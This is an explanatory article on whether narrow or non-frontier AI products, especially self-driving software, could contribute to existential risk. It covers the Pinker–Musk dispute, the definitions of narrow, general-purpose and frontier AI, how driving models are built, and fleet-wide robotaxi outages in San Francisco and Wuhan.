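# Existential risk from AI products that are not frontier systems

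## The question and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers and governments who worry about it mostly study frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. Much of the AI that companies sell is more specialized or less capable, such as software that steers cars, spam filters, tools that analyze X-rays, and chatbots running on last year's models. People disagree about whether such products can contribute to a disaster of that size, and about whether anyone can judge them separately from the companies that make them.

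Driving software is a good test case, partly because the Harvard cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, argued about it in public in February 2018.

### The exchange of February 2018

On a Wired podcast, Steven Pinker said Elon Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI were as overblown as the old predictions about the Y2K bug. If Musk really took the threat seriously, Pinker said, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars", which Pinker called the first kind of advanced AI that people were going to see. He added that Musk was evidently not worried about the cars deciding to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks, mowing people down" (Morris, 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker*).

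*Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (Schilling, 2018) quotes a sharper line from the same interview, in which Pinker accused Musk of hypocrisy for warning about AI while being "the world's most energetic purveyor of it". The podcast remark was probably less off-the-cuff than Morris took it to be, because Pinker makes the same aside in his book *Enlightenment Now*. Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* reprints the passage, in which Pinker writes that several smart people take the AI threat seriously, "if a bit hypocritically", and then immediately mentions Musk and the cars.

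Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that Pinker did not understand the difference between "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" and general AI, which "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". Compute power is the amount of arithmetic the computers can do. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a system with one acts to raise the score. If the function is open-ended, the job is never done.

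In April the magazine Quillette asked Pinker about Musk's distinction. Pinker answered in Quillette's *Steven Pinker* (2018) that general AI does not exist and is "probably an incoherent concept", because intelligence only means something relative to goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. He thought the case against doom also applied to stronger systems. He argued that a machine that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be stupid, and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge. Pinker still held this view five years later, when ChatGPT was in wide use. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT replace human writers?* (2023), he compared the idea of general intelligence to that of a "general machine".

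That dispute is much larger than the one about cars, and we don't have to settle it to consider the question about cars. We only have to distinguish software that does one job from software that does many. Chatbots have since made that difference easy to see, whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

### Three claims in one remark

Pinker's taunt only works if at least one of the following is true, and it runs them together:

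- Driving software is dangerous in itself.
- Driving software is a step towards something dangerous.
- The maker of driving software is answerable for the danger, whichever of the two it is.

Pinker was arguing that Musk ought to believe this, though Pinker himself believed none of it as a statement about extinction. In his tweet, Musk addressed only danger in the product itself. A car with no open-ended goal could still bring in money, data or engineering experience that helps somebody build the general AI Musk fears. Even Morris, who sided with Musk and found Pinker's remark "deeply silly", granted that work on Tesla's Autopilot "might make some contributions" to general AI.

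How much such a contribution matters depends on what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have found the same technique a month later, the carmaker has brought its discovery forward by a month. A product's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the product. It can be far smaller than the contribution appears to people inside the company.

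A product can also be dangerous in itself in more ways than either man allowed for. Both talked about machines that might decide to hurt people. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), prepared for the first international summit on AI safety, gives equal weight to loss of control over advanced systems and to misuse, where a bad actor uses AI for something like a biological or cyber attack. Neither misuse nor malfunction requires the machine to decide anything. Direct harm therefore has to include whatever a product does by its own action, by failing, or through misuse. Indirect harm reaches people through institutions, other systems or other risks that the product makes worse.

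The claim about the maker is different again, because whether Musk is a hypocrite doesn't determine whether the cars are dangerous. But the company does matter to the question, and more so than in 2018, because Musk's SpaceX now owns xAI, a developer of frontier models, and has been exploring a merger with Tesla.

### Models, products and developers

Much of the confusion in arguments like this one comes from using "AI" to mean a mathematical model, a product and a company at once. The most widely shared vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

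An AI model, on its account, is the trained network, the "raw, mathematical essence" of an application. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface or a filter that blocks harmful content. The ChatGPT app, for example, is a system, and GPT-4 was the model inside it.

An AI product is a little broader than a system. It is whatever a company sells or deploys, including the hardware, permissions and users as well as the software. For driving software, that includes the cameras, the brakes and whether a person has to watch the road. Permissions can matter more than anything in the network. A language model behind a chat window produces text for someone to read. If the same model is connected to an email account and a bank account, it can send messages and spend money, so the risks are quite different even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts,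 are the same.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines a developer as any organisation that "designs, builds, integrates, adapts or combines" models or systems. This includes a firm that buys a finished model and fits it into a dashboard. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, but it can build other systems too. Google DeepMind, for example, trains the Gemini models and also built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

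### Narrow and general-purpose

The *International AI Safety Report* describes narrow AI as specialised for "one specific task or a few very similar tasks". General-purpose AI can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. The UK government's glossary adds that what a narrow system learns from its task does not automatically transfer to other tasks.

General-purpose AI doesn't have to be as capable as the "general AI" in Musk's tweet. Musk meant something close to what people now call artificial general intelligence, which usually refers to AI that equals or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and translates is general-purpose even if it does some of those things badly. In 2018, one could divide AI into narrow systems, such as those in cars, and hypothetical superhuman ones. Many systems now fall between the two.

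The *International AI Safety Report* still counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose after a company has adapted it to a narrower set of tasks, and it counts any system containing that model as general-purpose too. For example, a shop's customer-service bot may discuss only refunds, but if it runs on a large language model, the model can still write code and explain organic chemistry. Instructions, and perhaps a filter, keep the bot to refunds. A product's advertised task is therefore weak evidence of what kind of model it contains, so whether driving software counts as general-purpose depends on how its makers build it today.

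Experts also disagree about where the line falls. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, lists the image generator DALL·E 3 as "powerful narrow AI", while both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* list it as general-purpose AI. The discussion paper also treats the protein-structure program AlphaFold as narrow, citing the 2021 version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind. None of these classifications is a factual mistake, because "a wide variety of tasks" has no agreed number attached. Someone who counts drawing a cat and drawing a cathedral as one task will get a different answer from someone who counts them as two.

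Some writers use "narrow" so broadly that the question would no longer make sense. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) counts every existing AI system as domain-specific, including large language models. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) measures narrowness by how much human work it takes to fit a system to a new setting, which makes most of the large models behind chatbots narrow too. That may be a good measure of autonomy, but both definitions put a parking assistant and the strongest chatbot in the world in the same category. Breadth of tasks separates them at least roughly.

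The *International AI Safety Report* leaves narrow AI out of its scope on the grounds that general-purpose AI has advanced fastest and its risks have been studied less. It still notes that narrow systems "can pose significant risks", giving biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations as examples, and it also mentions narrow AI in lethal autonomous weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, likewise sets self-driving cars aside as narrow systems. Citing either document as expert opinion that driving software is harmless would be a misreading.

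In 2023 the UK government went further, saying that some narrow systems could have dangerous capabilities and that nobody could yet be sure whether the most dangerous future systems would be narrow or general. It also said that general systems might use narrow ones as tools.

### What "frontier" adds

In 2023, the UK government defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The following year, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul signed safety commitments that used almost the same definition, without the word "today's". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note the omission in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and conclude that the frontier moves as models improve.

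A frontier model therefore has to be both general-purpose and among the most advanced models of its kind. A chess engine that beats every human is too narrow to qualify. An ageing chatbot may no longer be frontier, but that does not make it narrow. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* named GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, among the most advanced general-purpose models. The next edition, in February 2026, listed GPT-5 instead. GPT-4o could still summarise a court ruling or write a working program, but other models had passed it. A small chatbot trained to run on a phone is also general-purpose, though it may never have been near the frontier.

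Narrow systems are outside the frontier by definition, but so are many systems that are not narrow. The argument that a system is safe because its scope is limited may hold for a car that only drives, but it doesn't apply to an old chatbot. A lag behind the frontier is not much reassurance either, because an ability that alarmed people in the best model is just as alarming when another model gains it a few months later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse.

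*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists several other definitions of "frontier", including one that reserves the term for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Under that definition, a dangerous general-purpose model could hardly count as "not frontier", so part of the question would be settled in advance. Defining the frontier by relative capability avoids this problem.

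Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term "frontier" outright. Koessler and colleagues use it but acknowledge the accusation that it promotes a specific worldview. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sets out the complaint that talk of the frontier draws attention away from harms already happening and towards hypothetical doomsday scenarios. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because, in American history, people used the idea of a frontier to justify land grabs and exploitation.

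None of this changes which models meet the definition, but the definition could affect which systems get studied. If researchers and regulators sort AI by distance from the frontier, they will tend to look last at the systems behind it, and a lack of findings about those systems could simply mean that few people looked.

### Catastrophic and existential

Koessler and colleagues define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. "Catastrophic" and "existential" both describe severity. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover, as it did from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a drastic loss from which humanity would never recover, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

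Catastrophic and existential risks differ more than the number of deaths suggests. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would still leave more than seven billion people to rebuild. Evidence that a product could kill thousands is therefore a strong reason to regulate it, but only the start of a case that it threatens the species. Laws add to the confusion by setting their own thresholds for "catastrophic", some as low as dozens of deaths.

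### The order of the questions

With the terms fixed, anyone can put the same questions to any AI product, beginning with the product itself and working outwards to its maker and the law:

1. How narrow is the product, going by the model inside it as well as the task it performs?
2. What is the worst direct harm it could do, by its own action, by failing or through misuse?
3. Does it have one of the few narrow capabilities that could cause mass death?
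4. Could it do harm slowly, or in combination with many other systems?
5. What does it give to its maker's frontier work that the maker would otherwise lack?
6. Should people hold the product responsible, or the company?
7. On which side of the lines in existing laws and campaigns does it fall?

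## Judging whether a product is narrow

In 2018, driving software was easy to classify as narrow because it turned sensor readings into steering and braking and could not respond to unrelated requests. By 2026, some companies were building it from models that can describe a photograph or answer a question in English, so a product's advertised task is no longer enough to show whether it is narrow.

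A better test is what the system could do if it were not restricted to its intended job. An assessor first lists every kind of output the finished product can produce, then examines the trained models inside it, including what their makers built them from and which of the older abilities still work. The result can differ between a passenger, who has only a touchscreen, and an engineer who holds the weights and can retrain them. The system is narrow if neither can get it to do more than one task or a few closely related tasks.

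Judging whether a product is narrow involves three separate questions: how well it performs, how much it does without supervision, and how open-ended its goals are. People often use "narrow" to cover all three, and so mistake a very capable product for a general one.

### Performance and breadth

The best-known way of separating performance from breadth is the grid in "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper places each system in a row for performance and a column for generality. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a writing program is compared with people who can write.

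| Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive comments | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
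| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None |

A system can therefore be superhuman and narrow. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence better than any scientist, and in its original form it does nothing else. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but did most other tasks worse, so its overall rating was Emerging. The ratings in the general column would be very different today.

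Morris and colleagues expect that a car able to drive itself anywhere would perform at the Exceptional or Superhuman level but still be narrow. They also expect existential risks to appear mostly in general systems at the top two performance levels, and they think the risks of narrow systems come more from what people do with them. This forecast doesn't rule out existential risk from narrow systems, because people can misuse them.

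The grid is hard to apply to today's driving software because it has only two columns, and the paper doesn't specify which tasks count towards generality or how many a system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework that builds on the grid, aimed to fill that gap, which was still open in May 2026. It finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that other researchers have objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property at all.

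### Autonomy and goals

Those critics are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They score systems from 0 to 5 on generality and on three further properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, with more weight for physical surroundings than for simulated ones. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim up to goals that the system generates for itself without limit. They worked out four profiles:

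| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A generality score of 2 means a system masters closely related tasks with a shared structure, and a 3 means it succeeds across different domains. The line between narrow and general-purpose systems is usually drawn between these two scores. The Waymo car is on the narrow side, but it scores higher than both chatbots on autonomy and efficacy because it moves a two-tonne vehicle among pedestrians without a human driver. Narrowness limits the range of things a system can do, but it is a poor guide to how much the system does unsupervised.

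These scores are the researchers' judgements, not formal measurements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that a profile changes when a developer adds tools or memory, or deploys the same model somewhere new. Morris and colleagues also put autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to agent, and point out that designers can give a system less autonomy than its abilities would allow.

### From modules to a single network

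Engineers first built driving software as a chain of separate programs. A perception module found objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A prediction module estimated where each object would go in the next few seconds. A planning module chose a path, and a control module turned the path into steering and braking. People decided what each module passed to the next, such as a list of boxes labelled "pedestrian" or "truck".

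Software like this is clearly narrow, and it was also hard to maintain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the accumulated result "modular spaghetti" and recommends fewer, larger models.

The end-to-end approach replaces the chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs the car's motion. In the simplest version, training software compares the network's path with the one a human driver took, then adjusts all the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, wrote in a post reported by Teslarati that the corrections in the company's network flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Nobody has to specify in advance what the planning stage needs to know about a cyclist.

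Imitation isn't the only way to train such a network. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network inside simulators and deployed it in a driver-assistance product. One simulator was a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene.

Replacing several driving networks that each do part of the job with a single network trained end to end doesn't by itself make the software any broader. End-to-end training changes who designs the intermediate steps, but the job and the range of outputs stay the same.

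### General models enter the car

Adding vision-language models to driving systems, to help them handle rare events, was the change that matters more for narrowness. A network trained only on driving has thousands of examples of red lights but perhaps none of burning lorries. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes end-to-end systems as brittle in these cases. A vision-language model is trained on images and text of every kind, so it may already be able to recognise a fire and explain why a car shouldn't drive past it.

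Waymo gets that knowledge from the Gemini models of its sister company Google. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model with two parts. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and then trained further (fine-tuned) on driving data. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the second part can signal that the car should turn round, even if the lanes beside the fire are clear.

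In August 2026 Waymo still judged vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone. It also rejects a pure end-to-end design and runs a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made the same case against rivals in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He has a commercial reason to argue this, because a shortcut would erase Waymo's head start.

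NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, describes in more detail how its driving model, Alpamayo-R1, builds on a more general one. Alpamayo-R1 starts from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. About 24,700 of those, less than 1%, concerned driving. NVIDIA then added data from robotics, healthcare, retail and logistics, along with 100,000 new driving examples. Finally, it taught the model to give a short reason for each manoeuvre and attached a decoder that turns the model's output into a path. The design can use any off-the-shelf vision-language model as its core.

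The general part makes up most of the successor, Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA lists 34 billion parameters, of which 32 billion belong to the Cosmos reasoner and 2 billion, or about 6%, to the driving-specific component that produces paths.

At Tesla and the British company Wayve, the breadth seems to come more from extending a driving model than from adapting a chatbot. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page about a talk by Elluswamy, reports that Tesla is adapting the foundation model behind its cars for the humanoid robot Optimus. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company wants to spread its costs over "one large intelligence" that it can adapt quickly, instead of building a separate network for each use. Neither executive describes starting from a general language model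 in those remarks. But a network that drives a car and also controls a robot's hands would no longer be doing just a few closely related tasks.

### What fine-tuning and shrinking remove

A product fine-tuned from a general model may still be narrow, because fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned earlier. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in models fine-tuned for driving. They collected 1,000 images of rare road scenes and had models name the objects that mattered. A language model graded each object as clearly identified (1), vaguely identified (0.5) or missed (0). The fine-tuned model's average score divided by the original model's gives the share of this ability that it kept.

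The best driving model tested, RecogDrive-8B, scored 41.3, about three-quarters of its parent's 55.2. The worst kept about 30% of its parent's score. RecogDrive-8B did improve slightly on questions about traffic, from 42.4 to 45.5, so fine-tuning had added some driving skill while reducing general perception.

Robot training can look even more destructive. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL only on recordings of robot movements. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. Some of the knowledge needed to answer the questions may still be in its weights.

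Neither experiment tested the abilities that would matter most for a disaster, such as writing malicious code. That ability is very different from noticing a rock on the road, and a model could lose one and keep the other. Developers also regard forgetting as a defect. Mao and colleagues built an add-on that leaves the parent model's weights unchanged. Retention with the add-on was 79%, compared with 64% after ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. If methods like this spread, future driving models will keep more of their parent models' general ability.

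Shrinking a model is a separate step. Waymo's large "teacher" models don't fit in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. NVIDIA likewise offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for compact models that run on its in-car chip. A student learns from the teacher's outputs that engineers collect. If those are all driving paths and road scenes, the student is unlikely to pick up French or chemistry, even if the teacher has learned both. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also describes storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and may make a model less accurate but doesn't remove any of the tasks it can do.

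The software in a Waymo is therefore probably much narrower than Gemini. We can't be certain, because Waymo's two posts include no tests of what the student models can do outside driving.

### Musk's two criteria

In 2018 Musk distinguished cars from general AI by computing power, which he said differed by a factor of a million, and by whether the system had an open-ended goal. Computing power is a poor way to distinguish cars from frontier models, the nearest thing to general AI today.

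Version 15 of Tesla's driving software has 10 billion parameters, up from 1 billion, according to *特斯拉在美推出FSDv15 参数增至100亿* (人间百味集, 2026), a user's post on the Chinese portal Sina. A social media post is a weak source, but the number is plausible, since NVIDIA lists its Alpamayo models at 10 to 34 billion. Grok V9-Medium, a chatbot model from Musk's xAI, has 150 times as many parameters, at 1.5 trillion, according to *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (Tech Times, 2026).

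Size is only part of training compute. A common rule of thumb for this kind of network is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the small pieces into which engineers cut the training data. With 150 times the parameters, Grok would need about 6,700 times as many tokens to reach Musk's million. If Grok uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, it would need more still.

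The token counts for both models are missing. Even without them, we can work out how little training a car's network would have had if Musk's ratio held today. Suppose a frontier run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure that some laws use as a threshold.

1. A millionth of that is 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. A network with 10 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so 10²⁰ FLOP pays for roughly 1.7 billion tokens.
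3. Alpamayo-R1 by default turns one camera image into 160 tokens, which gives about 10 million images.
4. Seven cameras at ten frames a second produce 70 images a second, so the images would run out after about 41 hours of driving.

A frontier run ten times larger would raise that to about 410 hours, and NVIDIA's strongest image compression, up to 20-fold, would raise it further to about 8,300. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and one million miles at 30 miles an hour takes 33,000 hours. Companies train on a selection of what they record, so this isn't proof, but it would be strange to build a network that large and train it on so little data. The true ratio is probably well below a million. Waymo's posts don't give the parameter counts or training totals needed to do the same calculation for its cars.

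It is also unclear whose compute to count. If a small student model learned from a teacher that learned from Gemini, it has benefited from Gemini's training run without appearing to have used it.

Compute is a poor measure of narrowness because it tracks how capable a model is better than how many things it can do. For example, a small chatbot that runs on a phone is general-purpose, but a company could use as much compute as a frontier model requires to train a network that only drives cars.

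Musk's second criterion holds up much better. Alpamayo-R1 plans about six seconds ahead, as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. NVIDIA ties the model's reasoning to a closed list of 15 driving decisions, such as yielding, changing lane or pulling over. The factors that may influence a decision are open-ended, because anything can turn up on a road. So the system has to understand a wide range of situations but can respond in only a few ways.

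But a product's goals can be complicated without being open-ended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car a 4 for goal complexity, the same as Claude with tools, because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort. They reserve a 5 for systems that can generate their own goals without limit, whereas the car's task ends when it reaches the destination.

### Tools and agents

Musk's point about goals belongs to an older argument over whether people could make powerful AI safe by keeping it a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would instead work out the best action and carry it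 out. Karnofsky thought that even very capable AI could work like Google Maps, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later that Google Maps is safe mainly because the problem it solves is small. People agree on what makes a route good and can usually tell when one is silly. A system that advised on how to cure a disease, for example, would have to search a vast range of plans, predict their effects and rank them. To rank them, it would need some account of what people value. People reading the top-ranked plan might be unable to tell what it would really do, in which case having a human carry it out would provide little protection.

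In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that competition favours agents over tools, because a tool has to wait for a person, which makes it slower and more expensive. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns better than one that can't.

A driverless car is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, since it follows the route as well as finding it. Even supervised driving software acts first and lets the human interrupt. Branwen's economic argument fits cars well, because paying the driver is a large part of the cost of a taxi ride, and nobody could approve a new path every tenth of a second, which is roughly how often Alpamayo-R1 produces one.

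The argument about learning applies only partly to Waymo. Its software flags poor driving, generates better alternatives and trains on them, largely automatically. But the company runs this process away from the road, without the car choosing what to learn next, and releases a new version only after a safety review.

Yudkowsky's reply counts in the car's favour. A few seconds of steering is a small plan with fairly clear standards, and a separate program can check it before the wheels turn. On this view, the protection comes from the problem being limited, so the car keeps it even though it is no longer a tool. That protection would weaken if a company gave the same network a much wider set of jobs.

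### Worked examples

The driverless Waymo outputs only the car's movements and the signals that support them, and a passenger cannot make it do anything else. It is highly autonomous, but its goal is bounded. It counts as narrow unless tests show that its onboard models kept much more of Gemini's capabilities than driving requires. Having Gemini among its ancestors is not enough to make it general-purpose.

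The opposite mistake is to judge a product by its task alone. Alpamayo 2 Super is "driving software" too, but anyone can download the full model and question it in English, and 94% of it is a general reasoner. It is at best a borderline case of a narrow product, and arguably a general-purpose model that NVIDIA has specialised. A smaller model distilled from it could easily be narrow, so the same product family can include both narrow products and ones that are not.

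Marketing can make a product sound more capable or more general than it is. Tesla calls its system Full Self-Driving, but according to the Sina post about version 15, it is still below Level 3, the stage at which a driver may stop supervising under some conditions. Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model as "a frontier generative model", but the model is built to generate simulated driving scenes, which makes it too narrow to be a frontier model. New features may also make a product less narrow. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉* (2026), reports that version 15 also draws a realistic moving picture of the street on the dashboard, with a network generating each frame. This is a second kind of output, though closely related to driving.

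A protein-design model is simpler to classify. ProteinMPNN, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, takes the shape of a protein's backbone and returns amino-acid sequences likely to fold into it. It is narrow and very good at its task. It is also close to a pure tool, because a person has to choose the shape, read the output and make the protein. How dangerous such a model could be is a separate question that depends on what the proteins do. Larger biological models that people can adapt to many jobs are harder to classify, as the disagreement over AlphaFold 3 shows.

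The chatbot in a Tesla is general-purpose, even though it sits behind the same screen as the driving system. Tech Times states that Grok V9-Medium is the in-car assistant and has no part in driving. At one byte per parameter it would take up 1.5 terabytes, so it presumably runs in a data centre and the car supplies little more than a microphone and a speaker. Someone who asks it for directions is using a small part of what it can do. If Tesla lets it set the destination or send messages, its efficacy increases while its generality stays the same. One car can therefore contain a narrow system that acts in the physical world and a general one that mostly talks, and each has to be classified separately.

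## Estimating the worst that driving software could do

Narrow software can still kill people if it drives a two-tonne car through a city. The number it could kill in one event depends on how many cars can fail at the same time, how many of those are moving, and how many people each moving car kills.

### Why a fleet is different from many drivers

Robotaxis in a fleet run copies of the same software, so a mistake in one is usually a mistake in all of them, whereas a human driver who falls asleep doesn't make other drivers fall asleep. On 30 November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for driving into closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

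A shared fault can show up in different cars at different times. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Every car had the fault, but it only mattered when a car met a closed lane. Because the incidents were spread out, people had time to react. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

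Thousands of cars could fail in the same minute only if something affected them all at once, such as a faulty update, an error in a shared map, a dead mobile network, a power cut or an intruder's command. Remote updates let a company repair its whole fleet without calling in a single car, but they can spread a mistake just as quickly. Cars also share hardware, which no update can replace. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news aggregator that credits the outlet Electrek, mentions a chip flaw in a Tesla computer installed in roughly 4 million cars. The flaw slows the chip's memory and isn't known to be dangerous, but it shows how many cars can share one component.

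### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

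Too many cars needed help at once. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. It seems to have counted stops as cars. The two accounts are otherwise consistent. Waymo says over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the 63 manual retrievals in SFCTA's account are just under 4% of 1,593. Waymo also notes that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

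Even so, the cars got in the way of emergency crews. According to SFCTA, they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching the company. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo has since changed the system so that it can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and cars no longer need to ask for help at each dark traffic light.

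A similar failure in Wuhan, China, involved fewer cars but was more sudden. On 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number at 100 or more. Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Other vehicles rear-ended stationary ones, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), though the police reported no injuries.

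The police blamed a "system failure". According to 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stops them where they are. In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also called a communication breakdown the more likely explanation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had still not published the cause by September, when Apollo Go was running again in some outer districts. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China resumed robotaxi authorisations in July after suspending them for several months. A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to cope with a lost connection using only their onboard systems.

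Smaller incidents still occur. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

In all these cases the cars stopped, and in San Francisco and Wuhan engineers had programmed them to stop when unsure. An accidental failure across a fleet is therefore much more likely to block traffic than to kill many people. Stopping is not always safe, though. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. A fleet could kill thousands of people by hitting them only if the cars kept moving, which would probably require a deliberate attack or an exceptionally bad update.

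### Crash records

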